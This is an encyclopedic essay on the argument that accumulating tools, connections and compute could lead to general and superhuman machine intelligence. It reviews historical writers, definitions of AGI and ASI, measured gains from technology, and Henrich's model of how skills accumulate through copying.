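# Tools, machines and networks as a route to superhuman capability and general machine intelligence

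## The argument and its terms

Technology extends what people can do. A person with a crane can lift loads that no human body could move, an airline passenger can cross an ocean in hours, and a cheap computer can do more arithmetic in a second than anyone could do by hand in a lifetime. Human bodies and brains changed very little while these abilities appeared. Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue from this history that the process that made people with tools so much more capable than people without them is continuing, and that it could produce a machine with general intelligence.

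The idea has roots in 1960s computing research. It also draws on the study of cumulative culture, the knowledge and technique that people pass on and improve over generations until no single person could have invented them.

### The steps of the argument

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Human bodies and brains have barely changed over the period in which people built up their technology.
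2. Tools have nevertheless made people superhuman at particular tasks, in the sense that a person with the tool does far better than any unaided human (one person without tools, records or helpers).
3. The gains accumulated. People kept what others had worked out and added to it, and they did so faster when there were more of them and when they had better connections to one another, as the "collective brain" hypothesis predicts. In recent decades compute, the amount of calculation available, has become a further input.
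4. The same process now builds machines that do cognitive work, including some of the work of designing better machines.

In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, the engineer Engelbart (1962) illustrated how the first two steps fit together with the example of a person from a society without cars, libraries or telephones. This person's senses, muscles and mind are as good as anyone's, but they cannot drive through traffic, request a library book or telephone a colleague. They lack the background of indirect knowledge and procedure that other people acquire from their culture through long training in small steps.

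In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) make the boldest claim about how gains accumulate. They argue that every earlier leap in intelligence came from a new form of collective thinking and none from an upgrade to individual brains. Their sequence starts with primate groups and continues through language to writing, law and bureaucracy. They give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounting system did for the economy. In their view, the system was functionally more intelligent than he was. They place AI next in the sequence because developers train large language models on the accumulated written output of human societies. The later examples fit the thesis better than the primate one, which fits badly because the hypothesis they cite for it links larger social groups to larger brains.

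In *Superintelligence*, a short essay, the philosopher Bostrom (2009) tells the same history with a different emphasis. He writes that humanity owes its position to its brains, and that human brain power is arguably the chief limit on how fast civilisation develops. If he is right, a machine that supplies more brain power relieves that limit. In the account given by Evans and his co-authors, the organisation of people and machines matters more than the power of any one machine.

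The newest tools also differ in kind from the older ones. A tool augments a person when it raises what they can do but the work still needs them. A machine substitutes for a person when it does the work and the person no longer improves the result. Cranes, telescopes and account books have mostly augmented people, at least those who direct them. A machine that does research by itself would be a substitute, and no number of examples of augmentation proves that substitution will follow. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, the economist Hanson treats the two as effects that occur together and change in relative strength. In his growth model, computers first do only the few jobs where their advantage is greatest, and human wages rise with computer productivity. Eventually computers do most jobs, and substitution can then dominate and wages can fall.

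### Four conclusions

People who accept all four steps still draw different conclusions from them, and they often run the conclusions together.

The mildest claim is that humanity with its tools is already superhuman. It requires no assumptions about future machines, and it is plainly true if the comparison is with an unaided person.

A second group of writers concludes that the process will go on to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine about as capable as a typical person across most cognitive tasks. Success at particular tasks does not establish this. Improving a crane, for example, does not bring it closer to doing the work of a telescope. The conclusion also requires that machines can acquire the general ability with which people choose, combine and invent their tools. Wilks (2019), a computer scientist, objected here that it was far from obvious that the historical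 augmentation of human intelligence was a series of steps towards superintelligence, because there is no general agreement that human intelligence has risen over time. His objection does not refute the history of tools, which places the gains outside the brain, but it does show that people can do more with better tools without becoming more intelligent.

The claim that enlarging the three inputs (people, connections and compute) is enough, without new ideas, is stronger still. AGI could come out of the process and still depend on an idea that nobody has had yet. In *From AGI to ASI*, a report written mostly at Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) distinguish four possible routes to progress beyond AGI: larger versions of existing systems, new AI paradigms, large collectives of AI systems, and AI that improves AI. They allow that all four may operate at once. Someone who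 believes that more input is sufficient is assuming either that new paradigms are unnecessary or that more input will reliably produce them.

Finally, gradual causes can have abrupt effects. Some conclude that there will be no sudden break because the process has been gradual, and the AI researcher François Chollet has defended this position against several critics. But in Hanson's model, computers improve smoothly and the trend in wages still reverses. Genewein and his co-authors describe a more dramatic possibility. If AI speeds up AI research, the rate of growth can rise with the quantity that is growing. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth, and on paper it reaches infinity in a finite time. In real systems, frictions bend the curve into an S-shape long before that, but nobody knows where the frictions in AI research begin. Such a curve has no jumps, but people living near its steep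 part would have very little time to react.

### Superhuman compared with whom

Whether something is "superhuman" depends on the human it is compared with. Three baselines recur in the literature: an unaided person, a person with tools, and an organised group. A pocket calculator is superhuman at long division compared with an unaided person, but has no advantage over a person who owns a calculator. Vinge (1993) remarked in *Technological Singularity* that someone with a PhD and a good computer workstation could probably get the top score on any written intelligence test. The person and workstation together would be superhuman next to an unaided candidate but unremarkable next to another PhD holder with the same equipment.

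The organised group sets a much higher standard. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) attributes a significant part of human problem-solving capacity to institutions, meaning the rules, norms and organisations that coordinate people at scales and over periods that no individual could manage. On that account, a machine that cannot take part in institutions lacks something that general intelligence needs. Evans and colleagues go further and doubt that "human scale" has a clear meaning, because human intelligence is already collective. In practice, though, it is easy to set a definite standard, such as one person working alone for a day or a company of a given size and budget.

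Much confusion comes from changing the baseline partway through an argument. Humanity is superhuman compared with one unaided person, but not compared with the largest organised group, because humanity is that group. Bostrom saw this difficulty in his 2014 book, also called *Superintelligence*. He tied his threshold for a superintelligent collective to the early twenty-first century, and granted that present-day humanity might be approaching superintelligence by Pleistocene standards. The book also sets out successive levels for a machine, which are summarised in the online reading guide *Superintelligence 6*. The machine first passes the level of an individual human, then a crossover at which most further improvement comes from the machine itself, then the point at which one system is as capable as all of human civilisation, and only then reaches "strong superintelligence".

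### Definitions of AGI and ASI

Genewein and colleagues define their two main terms by comparison with human performance. An AGI is roughly as intelligent as a single human and reaches the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, because existing AI already is. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins, don't count as ASIs because each surpassed people in only one domain. A system that only matched human experts in every domain would fall between the two definitions.

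Behind these informal definitions is a formal measure from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two of the report's co-authors. It scores an agent π by its average performance over all computable tasks:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every computable environment μ. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected reward in μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that generates μ, so simpler environments carry more weight. Nobody can calculate the score exactly. Genewein and his co-authors use it to support the idea that intelligence lies on a continuum, which is why they accept rough thresholds.

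The report observes that a threshold based on human performance is a moving target, because people become more capable as their technology, textbooks and schooling improve. In the extreme case, people could reach ASI level at any task by first building an ASI and then giving it the task. The report therefore compares an ASI with hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated, expert-level people who work for ten years on a single problem, using the technology and cultural artefacts available in 2010. Each group is about the size of a whole specialised research field or a large corporation. An ASI must reliably do better than such groups, and it should also finish sooner, by a factor of perhaps ten or more.

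In 2010, the people in this test would have had the internet, search engines and supercomputers. The test therefore uses the organised-group baseline with tools fixed at that date, and a machine could pass it while adding much less to what later groups could do for themselves with later AI. The report considers a stricter definition that avoids this problem, under which a system counts as an ASI if it performs virtually identically alone and with a large group of humans. The report calls this the "human obsolescence" definition, which amounts to complete substitution in cognitive work. It sets the definition aside partly because the name is misleading. Even if people could add no thinking to such a system, they would still be needed to direct it towards results that people find worthwhile.

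### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

*AI as IA* (2025) quotes Bostrom's general definition of superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The definition doesn't specify how such an intellect would be built, so it does not exclude a network of people and machines. Bostrom's 2014 book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. The educational website AISafety.info illustrates them by discussing how far corporations already qualify.

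A *speed superintelligence* can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. An example would be a system that programmed an operating system in one minute, which no corporation can do, however many people it hires.

Bostrom uses *collective superintelligence* to mean a hypothetical system of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing mind or group across a wide range of very general fields. Corporations come closest to this form, though none is powerful enough to qualify. A company can design every part of a smartphone, which is far beyond any one person, because the job divides into pieces that individuals can work on in parallel.

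A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. AISafety.info offers Einstein as a small-scale analogy, suggesting that ten thousand average physicists working together would probably have failed to invent general relativity. This is a guess that nobody can test. Einstein is also an imperfect example of individual ability, since he relied on geometry that earlier mathematicians had developed, and his friend Marcel Grossmann helped him use it.

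The history of tools and institutions supports the collective form most directly, because adding people and connections helps with work that divides into parts. That history gives much weaker grounds for expecting a mind that is better in quality. Whether an increase in quantity can produce better quality is one of the main points on which the argument depends.

### Origins, 1960 to 1993

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist Licklider (1960) proposed a close working partnership between people and computers. In 1957 he had recorded his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think: finding information, calculating, plotting graphs. He once spent several hours putting six sets of experimental data into comparable form, then needed only a few seconds to see the answer. He admitted that a sample of one was inadequate. In the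 partnership, people would set goals, form hypotheses and judge results, and machines would do the routine work in between. He distinguished this from the "mechanically extended man" of earlier technology, in which machines merely lengthened the human arm or eye, and from automation, in which the remaining people do whatever proved infeasible to automate. He conceded that machines would probably outdo the brain at most of its functions eventually, after an interim that might last 10 years or 500.

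Two years later Engelbart proposed a programme to improve people's ability to understand and solve complex problems. He argued for improving the whole system of a trained person together with artefacts, language and methods of work. He recommended pursuing the quickest gains first and using the added effectiveness to achieve the next ones, which would make the process self-reinforcing while keeping people in it. He saw no reason why personal intellectual effectiveness should not improve as much as personal travel had since the days of horses and sailing boats, though he had no measurements to support the comparison.

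The statistician I. J. Good described a similar loop without people. Good (1962) imagined educating a machine, teaching it how it was built and asking it to design a larger and more economical one, after which science would develop explosively. His 1965 article "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" gave the idea its lasting form, and Chalmers takes the basic argument in *The Singularity* from it. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did. His inference also depends on comparing the machine with the cleverest individual. Designing computers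 takes large organised groups, and a machine could surpass every individual without surpassing a whole industry.

Vinge brought the two traditions together in 1993. He named four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. He called the work on networks and interfaces intelligence amplification, and thought it was very likely an easier route than pure AI because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. He therefore saw gradual augmentation as a way to reach a sudden break, the "Singularity", after which older models of human affairs would no longer apply. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge also distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent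 mind running very fast, from "strong" superhumanity, which would differ in more than speed. He doubted that a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight. One way he could be wrong, he wrote, was if people failed to automate the design work behind better hardware. Performance curves would then level off in the early 2000s, leaving some very powerful machines but no runaway growth in intelligence.

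## Measured gains in strength, speed, sensing, memory and calculation

The second step of the argument, that tools have made people superhuman at particular tasks, is based on measurements, some of which go back centuries. The table compares an unaided person with the best recent machine in six abilities. Each ratio divides the larger figure by the smaller, and most figures are rounded.

| Ability | Unaided person | Milestones | Recent record | Ratio | New physical principles |
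|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sustained power | 100 watts over a working day | Roman water wheel, 2 kilowatts; Newcomen's steam engine, 1712, 4 kilowatts; Parsons's steam turbine, 1884, 7.5 kilowatts | 1.75 gigawatts, one turbine at Taishan, China (2018) | 18 million | Falling water; heat turned into motion; steam spinning a bladed shaft |
| Travel speed | 45 km/h, peak of the fastest sprint | Galloping horse, 70 km/h; the locomotive *Rocket*, 1829, 48 km/h; Bell X-1 aircraft, 1947, 1,100 km/h | 40,000 km/h, crews returning from the Moon (since 1968) | 900 | Steam on rails; rocket thrust, which needs neither ground nor air to push against |
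| Smallest detail seen | 0.1 millimetres | Leeuwenhoek's bacteria, 1670s, 1 micrometre; electron microscope, 1930s | 0.02 nanometres, electron microscopy (2021) | 5 million | Glass lenses; electrons, with a far shorter wavelength than light |
| Faintest light seen | Star of magnitude 6 | Galileo's telescope, 1609, about 10 times fainter; photography, 1880s | Galaxies of magnitude 31, Hubble Space Telescope (2012) | 10 billion | Lenses and mirrors; plates and detectors that accumulate light |
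| Stored information | About 125 megabytes | Clay tablets, about 3200 BC; printing press, about 1450; first hard disk, 1956, 4 megabytes | 245 terabytes, one solid-state drive (2025) | 2 million | Marks outside the brain; magnetised spots; trapped electric charge |
| Calculation rate | 1 unit: two five-digit numbers added in 7 seconds | Adding machine, 1909, 6 units; typical 1940s machine, 1,700 units | 10²¹ units, the LineShine supercomputer, China (2026) | 10²¹ | Geared wheels; electronic switches |

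Each ratio depends on what is being compared. A champion cyclist can hold 400 watts for an hour, and using that as the baseline lowers the power ratio from 18 million to about 4 million. The speed row covers only vehicles with people aboard. It excludes NASA's uncrewed Parker Solar Probe, which passed the Sun in 2024 at about 690,000 kilometres an hour, though the Sun's gravity supplied most of that speed. The row for small things covers only detail in images. It excludes the LIGO observatory, which detected gravitational waves in 2015 by measuring a change in length of about one four-hundredth of a proton's diameter.

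The faintest galaxies in Hubble's deepest image are 25 magnitudes fainter than the faintest star visible to the eye. Every five magnitudes is a factor of 100 in brightness, so these galaxies are ten billion times fainter. Hubble's 2.4-metre mirror gathers about 120,000 times as much light as a 7-millimetre pupil. Most of the remaining factor of about 85,000 comes from electronic detectors that added up light over some two million seconds, and from Hubble's position above the atmosphere.

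The human baseline is least certain for memory. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated that an adult retains about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, of learned information. Estimates based on the number of connections between brain cells are millions of times higher, and by those estimates the largest single drive would have no advantage over human memory.

### Computing since hand calculation

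The longest careful series is for calculation. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist Nordhaus (2007) collected data on 253 devices, from early calculators to the personal computers of 2006. He set one unit of computer power as the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers by hand in 7 seconds and multiplies them in 80. His figures for hand calculation come from a 1909 monograph by Burroughs, a maker of adding machines, from estimates by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and from his own tests.

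No single test suits both a clerk and a modern computer, so Nordhaus linked several together. For machines built before about 1944 he used the time they took to add. For later ones he used indexes that also counted memory and the size of the numbers a machine could handle, and for recent ones he used suites of demanding programs. Moravec's index shows how such a measure works:

power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length/2] ÷ [(7 × addition time + multiplication time)/8]

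The top line estimates how much information one operation delivers. The bottom line is the average time per operation, assuming seven additions for every multiplication. For the hand calculator, this time is about 16 seconds.

When an index chains different tests together, a small bias at each link could matter over a trillion-fold range. To check his index, Nordhaus timed a personal computer doing 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions, and put the times directly into Moravec's formula. By this measure the computer was 470 billion times as powerful as hand calculation, about 15 per cent more than the 410 billion given by his chained index.

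He found that computer power rose by a factor of about 2 trillion between 1850 and 2006. The price of a calculation in constant dollars fell by a factor of 7 trillion. Its price in hours of labour fell further, by a factor of 73 trillion, because wages rose faster than other prices.

Almost all of the gain in computing productivity came after the Second World War. Until then, productivity grew by about 3 per cent a year, close to the average for the whole economy, and the best machines were only ten to a hundred times as fast as hand calculation. From 1945, productivity grew by an average of 45 per cent a year. A statistical test dates the change to 1944, though the data are also consistent with a break in the years just before or after.

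The early figures are rough, and estimates for the same pre-war machine can differ by a factor of three. Nordhaus also left out software, networks, reliability and portability. He thought that, if anything, the index understated the gain, because many things people now do with computers were impossible at any price in 1850.

### One ratio step by step

His unit makes it possible to extend the series to 2026. The fastest supercomputer on the TOP500 (2026) ranking is LineShine, in Shenzhen. It performed 2.198 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations a second (2.198 exaflops) on the Linpack test, which involves solving a very large set of linear equations. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) puts this at about 80 per cent of the machine's theoretical peak.

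1. For supercomputers, Nordhaus used a rough conversion of 475 units for each operation per second.
2. LineShine's power is therefore 2.198 × 10¹⁸ × 475, or about 1.04 × 10²¹ units.
3. Hand calculation is one unit, so the ratio is about 10²¹, or a thousand billion billion.

A direct estimate gives nearly the same answer as the seemingly arbitrary conversion factor. The Linpack test uses numbers of about 16 digits and roughly equal amounts of addition and multiplication. The time to add by hand grows in proportion to the number of digits, from 7 seconds for five digits to about 22 for sixteen, while the time for long multiplication grows with the square of the number of digits, from 80 seconds to about 820. The average is about 420 seconds per operation, which would make LineShine about 9 × 10²⁰ times as fast as a person with a pencil (2.198 × 10¹⁸ × 420).

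LineShine may not be the world's most powerful computer. Shilov (2026) reported in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* that AI data centres are absorbing the new hardware, and their owners seldom enter them in the ranking. The November 2026 list had only 27 new systems, the fewest on record.

### The world's capacity to store, communicate and compute

A record-setting machine is a poor measure of what a whole society can do. Hilbert and López (2011) tried to estimate the global total in *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*. They tracked 60 technologies from 1986 to 2007, including books, vinyl records, video cassettes, telephones, games consoles and hard disks, using more than 1,100 sources. For each technology, they multiplied the number of devices by the performance of each device.

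They counted storage as if every device were full and computing as if every computer ran all the time, but for communication they counted only what people and organisations actually sent. They also converted all content into "optimally compressed" bytes, the smallest size to which the best software could reduce it, so that the format of the content would not affect the count.

In *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity*, a follow-up with slightly revised figures, Hilbert and López (2012) estimated that stored information grew from 2.6 exabytes in 1986 to 309 exabytes in 2007, or about 25 per cent a year. (An exabyte is a billion gigabytes.) Two-way telecommunication grew by 28 per cent a year, general-purpose computing by 61 per cent, and broadcasting by 7 per cent, barely faster than the world economy.

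The inventory excludes the human brain on the ground that its capacity had stayed roughly constant. This claim, which is also the first step of the argument about tools, was inferred from the slowness of biological evolution, not measured.

Later figures exist for all three quantities, but they use different units and can't simply continue the series:

- **Storage.** In an update, Hilbert (2018), in *Information Quantity*, estimated 4.6 zettabytes for 2014 (a zettabyte is 1,000 exabytes). The market-research firm IDC counted 7.9 zettabytes of installed capacity in 2021, according to IDC's *Worldwide Enterprise Global StorageSphere by Vertical Industry Forecast, 2022-2026*, without adjusting for compression. That was about one terabyte for every person alive, or 8,000 times Landauer's estimate of what one person remembers.
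- **Communication.** International Telecommunication Union (ITU) data in Gaudiaut (2026), in *Internet Traffic Is Surging Worldwide*, put internet traffic in 2025 at about 7,300 exabytes on fixed networks and 1,500 on mobile ones. The total had grown by about 19 per cent a year since 2020. For 2007, Hilbert and López had estimated 65 exabytes of two-way telecommunication.
- **Computing.** Recent counts concentrate on AI chips. *Largest AI Data Center* gives the world's stock at the end of March 2026 as equal to 20.2 million of Nvidia's H100 processors. The research organisation behind this unit warns in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* that it comes from specifications on paper, and that real performance can differ.

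Storage capacity has a long record of exponential growth, but that growth may not continue every year. IDC's *Worldwide Global StorageSphere Forecast, 2025–2029* (2025) describes accelerating data production but restraint in building new capacity. IDC's *Enterprise Storage Systems Market Insights* (2026) reports that by the second quarter of 2026, the price of one large class of business storage had risen from about $0.29 to $0.39 per gigabyte in three months. IDC expected shipments of capacity to fall that year.

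Traffic is also an imperfect measure of how many others a person can learn from, which is the kind of connectivity that matters for the argument. Much of the growth comes from streaming, and a film takes up far more bytes than a letter that teaches somebody a new technique. Access is uneven too. ITU's *Mobile broadband traffic is growing faster* (2025) puts traffic per subscription in the least developed countries at about a third of the world average.

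### More units, redirected effort and new principles

People can get more done by adding units, such as rowers on a galley. They can also redirect effort, as with a lever, or adopt a new principle, as engineers did when they used heat instead of muscle to drive machines.

Adding units works well when their contributions sum. Power sums, so 18 million labourers could in theory match the turbine at Taishan. Adding rowers to a boat increases its speed much less. A single sculler covers 2,000 metres in about six and a half minutes, and a crew of eight takes about five minutes and twenty seconds. The crew has eight times the muscle but is only about a fifth faster, because the drag of the water rises steeply with speed. For some abilities, extra people add nothing. For example, a million runners go no faster than the quickest of them, and a million unaided eyes cannot see a galaxy of magnitude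 31.

People can easily divide arithmetic among themselves, but there are too few people to match LineShine by hand. Keeping up with it would take more than a hundred billion planets, each with eight billion people calculating with pencils.

A lever trades distance for force. Someone who pushes one end with 100 newtons through a metre can lift 1,000 newtons at the other end through ten centimetres. The work is 100 joules at both ends, so the lever can deliver no more energy than the person supplies. A bicycle also redirects the rider's effort. In 2016 a cyclist in a streamlined shell reached 144 kilometres an hour on muscle power, about three times the speed of the fastest sprinter.

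Early calculating aids brought gains of similar size. Nordhaus describes a 1946 contest in Tokyo in which a Japanese abacus champion beat an American expert on an electric calculator at addition, averaging 75 seconds to the American's 120. He estimates that the champion was about four and a half times as fast as someone calculating by hand, but that people with the lowest grade of abacus licence were only about 10 per cent faster. The Burroughs adding machine let a clerk do nine minutes' work in a minute and a half. In each case a person still had to enter every number, which limited the overall speed.

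Electronics removed that limit by letting a machine take its next instruction from its own memory. The typical device in Nordhaus's data had a power of about 18 units in 1900–1939 and 75 million in the 1970s, a gain of about 4 million-fold, as engineers went from gears to relays, vacuum tubes and transistors. From the 1970s to 2000–2006 the typical device improved by a further factor of 11,000, mostly with microprocessors and without any change in the basic design of a computer. The gain was therefore much larger in the period when the operating principles changed, although engineers were also refining each kind of machine throughout that period.

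The other rows of the table fit this pattern, although a new principle often starts out worse than the best version of the old one. *Rocket* was slower than a galloping horse. Parsons's first turbine produced 7.5 kilowatts in 1884, eight years after a piston steam engine of about a megawatt had powered the machinery at the Philadelphia exhibition. But the turbine had a higher limit, and engineers then raised its output by a factor of more than 200,000 through larger machines, hotter steam and better materials. Microscopes show more clearly how a principle can set a limit. In an ordinary light microscope, the wavelength of light blurs details smaller than about 200 nanometres, and neither better-ground lenses nor more microscopes can fix this. Electron microscopes overcame the limit by using electrons instead of light.

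Hilbert (2014), in *How much of the global information and communication explosion*, made a more exact separation for the years 1986 to 2007. He split the growth in capacity into three factors that multiply together:

growth in capacity = growth in number of devices × growth in hardware performance × growth from software

The number of general-purpose computers grew by 8 per cent a year and the performance of each by 49 per cent. Over 21 years, that compounds to about five times as many computers, each about 4,300 times as powerful. The estimate for computing leaves out software improvements because there were no adequate data on better algorithms. For storage, the same calculation gives 2.6 times as many devices, 5 times as much hardware capacity in each, and 9 times as much content in the same space because of compression. By 2000 the number of storage devices had levelled off at 22 or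 23 per person, but total capacity kept growing by 28 per cent a year.

"Better" in this calculation covers both refinement and new principles, so the calculation cannot separate their contributions. It does show that the growth did not come mainly from building more of the same machines.

Among supercomputers, however, adding units has since become more important. The fastest in 2006, IBM's Blue Gene/L, had 131,072 processors and performed 280,600 billion operations a second. LineShine is about 7,800 times as fast, with 105 times as many processor cores, each about 75 times as fast as one of Blue Gene/L's. The gain per core comes partly from doing more operations at once. Each LineShine core completes about 160 billion operations a second, but modern processors' clocks tick only a few billion times a second, so a core must be doing dozens of operations simultaneously. Over these twenty years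 the top speed grew by about 57 per cent a year, compared with 87 per cent between 1993 and 2006.

This history gives mixed support to the claim that more people, connections and compute are enough without new ideas. Refining and multiplying one kind of machine has produced large gains over a few decades. But over a century or more, every series in the table has at least one point where more of the existing method would have achieved little, and somebody had to find another method.

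### What the records leave out

Every gain in the table is narrow. LineShine, for example, managed 22 petaflops, or 1 per cent of its Linpack speed, on a second test in the same ranking. Both tests consist of solving linear equations, but the second makes the machine spend much more of its time fetching data from memory. The Linpack figure therefore cannot represent the machine's speed at computing in general, let alone its ability to think.

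The choice of abilities also overstates the gains from tools, since a table of abilities chosen at random would have far smaller ratios. Nordhaus studied calculation partly because he could measure it directly and engineers had kept careful records for half a century. Nobody has comparable data for sound judgement, settling quarrels or choosing worthwhile questions. Some activities that people can time have hardly sped up. Teaching a child to read, for example, still takes a few years.

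Counts of stored information have a further problem, because bytes measure space and most of them hold copies or pictures. *World's Data Storage Capacity Reaches 295 Exabytes*, Rashid's report on the inventory, gives paper's share of the world's stored information as 0.33 per cent in 1986 and 0.007 per cent in 2007, although the amount stored on paper more than doubled over those years. Few people would say that video cassettes held most of what humanity knew in the analogue period, though they accounted for a large share of the total.

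Hilbert and López estimate that the DNA in one adult's 60 trillion cells holds more information than all the world's storage devices did in 2007. But nearly every cell has the same genome, which is about 750 megabytes, so without the duplicates the total would fit on a memory stick.

Stored information is useful only when someone finds the right page and understands it, and Licklider spent most of his thinking time on that kind of preparation. The world's storage grew by a factor of about 120 between 1986 and 2007, while a reader's speed and working hours stayed much the same. Search engines have relieved part of this bottleneck, and machines that can interpret what they retrieve may relieve more, but a storage total in zettabytes doesn't measure either improvement.

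### Bearing on general intelligence

Of the six rows, only calculation has much to do with general intelligence, because a computer can run any program that someone writes for it. Nordhaus suggested that computers and software might be the ultimate general-purpose technology, apart from humans. He noted in 2007 that computers were approaching the computational capacity of the human brain.

Comparisons of computers with brains by operations per second are weaker than they look, because an instruction and a nerve impulse are different events. The world's computers together carried out as many instructions a second in 1999 as one brain can produce nerve impulses, and matched 64 brains by 2007, according to a count on the web page for Hilbert and López's 2011 paper. On the same count, LineShine alone would exceed twenty brains. The computers of 1999 nevertheless did not have one person's intelligence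 between them. Enough operations may be necessary for general intelligence, but they are plainly insufficient without a suitable program.

The same page has an example of how much a computer's performance depends on its program. IBM's Watson beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 with about 0.001 per cent of the world's general-purpose computing capacity.

Living standards in the United States have risen far less than computing power. Nordhaus estimated that American workers had about 0.001 units of computer power for each hour they worked in 1900, about one unit by the middle of the century, and 10¹² in 2005. He explained that as calculation became cheaper, the value of one more calculation probably fell by a similar amount. Computers, software and office equipment were also a small part of the economy's capital, rising from 0.1 per cent in 1945 to 2.3 per cent in 2000.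 If a shortage of arithmetic had been holding people back, the trillion-fold increase since mid-century should have changed far more than it did. This objection applies less to uses of computing that nobody could attempt until it became cheap enough, such as large AI models.

Nadin (2017) makes a more sweeping objection in *"In folly ripe. In reason rotten" Putting machine theology to rest*. He argues that digital computation has no access to meaning and can at most mimic the creative side of life. He regards deep learning, the method behind most current AI, as extremely effective data processing that its admirers mistake for thought. He relies heavily on the proof by Alan Turing and others that no mechanical procedure can decide the truth of every mathematical statement, and he writes that people do prove theorems, but not mechanically.

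The proof shows that no single procedure settles every case, which is not enough to support Nadin's conclusion. Nobody has shown that people can settle every case either, and a machine could fall well short of that standard and still match a person across most cognitive tasks. Nadin's distinction between data processing and intelligence is better supported, because the series in this section measure only processing. They show that AI builders can use vastly more arithmetic than Turing's generation could. To find out whether that arithmetic produces general ability, researchers have to test what particular programs can do with it.

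## Models of how people, connections and machines accumulate technology

Several researchers have built formal models to try to explain the measured growth in human abilities. In most of these models, people's brains stay the same. Technology improves or decays depending on how many people there are, how well they learn from one another and, in the newest models, how much of the research can be done by machines.

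### The collective brain

In *What Makes Us Smart?*, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) argue that human cleverness comes mainly from sharing information within communities and across generations, and much less from the raw power of individual brains. Most inventions recombine ideas already in circulation. This would explain why several people have often arrived at the same idea independently, as with calculus, the telephone and natural selection.

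A community that learns and invents in this way is a collective brain. According to the hypothesis, its inventiveness depends on its size, the connections between its members, how faithfully they pass on what they know, and how differently they think. A larger population is more likely to hit on new ideas and less likely to lose rare knowledge when the few people who hold it die. The same person should therefore seem more creative in a large network than in a small one.

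### Henrich's model of copying

Henrich (2004) had already modeled part of this idea mathematically in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*. He wanted to explain why the people of Tasmania seem to have lost complex tools after rising seas cut them off from Australia.

1. A group of N people vary in some skill, such as making nets. Their skills follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of unusually good performers. Its spread is β, and its average lies 0.577β above its peak.
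2. The best of the N people is, on average, better than the group's average by β ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm.
3. Everyone then tries to copy the best performer. Copying is hard, and the most common result is a skill that falls short by α. Results vary around that point with the same spread β, so the average copier falls short by α − 0.577β.
4. The change in the group's average skill is the gain from choosing the best performer minus the loss in copying:

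change in average skill = β ln N − (α − 0.577β) = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

If β is 1 and α is 6, a group of 100 loses about 0.8 units of skill in each round of copying, while a group of 1,000 gains about 1.5. Somewhere in between, gains and losses cancel. Setting the change to zero gives the threshold population:

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

The threshold is about 227 people when α/β is 6 and about 616 when it is 7. Each increase of 1 in α/β multiplies the threshold by about 2.7.

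The threshold rises steeply with α/β because copiers who outdo the person they copied quickly become rarer. When α/β is 6, about one copier in 400 does so. A group of 227 can expect such a copier slightly more often than once every two rounds, which is just enough to make up for everybody else's losses. When α/β is 7, only about one copier in 1,100 does so, and the group has to be proportionally larger.

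Suppose the pool of learners shrinks from 4,000 to 1,000. A skill with a ratio of 6 still improves, though at about half the earlier rate. A skill with a ratio of 8, which had been improving by 0.9β a round, now declines by 0.5β a round. A small group can therefore get better at simple techniques while it loses complicated ones. The decline stops once people are using a version of the skill simple enough for a group their size to maintain.

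Variation between copiers is useful in this model because it produces the rare improvements, even though much of it consists of mistakes. Henrich also let people copy their parents part of the time. If they copy the best performer only a fraction p of the time, the change in each round is multiplied by p, but the threshold does not change.

The logarithm in the formula comes from the Gumbel distribution's long upper tail. Henrich repeated the calculation with a logistic distribution and found no qualitative difference, but this was a mild test because its upper tail thins out at the same rate. A normal distribution's tail thins out faster. Going from a thousand people to a million doubles the best performer's lead over the average under a Gumbel distribution, but increases it by only about half under a normal one. If copiers could improve on the original only up to a fixed limit, extra people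 would eventually stop mattering. The model also assumes that everyone can identify and reach the single best performer, which is easier in a village than in a country.

### Connections and combinations

In Henrich's model, N is the number of people whose skills a learner can observe and try to copy, which may be much larger or smaller than the local population. Roads, writing and the internet can all raise N without population growth.

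In a group of n people, the number of possible links between pairs is n(n−1)/2, which grows roughly with the square of the group's size. Ten people have 45 possible links and a thousand people have 499,500. The benefits don't necessarily grow as fast, because using a link takes time. In a group of 41, spending an hour a week with each of the others would fill a person's forty-hour week. A person who can keep up with 150 contacts has the same limit whether the population is a million or a billion. If everyone had 150 contacts, eight billion people would have 600 billion working links, about one in every 53 million possible links.

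Books and broadcasts reduce the sender's work, since one author can reach a million readers, but every reader still has to spend hours reading. Machines read much faster than people, but each one also has to do its own reading. If a thousand AI agents each write a thousand-word report and read everyone else's, they read about a billion words in total.

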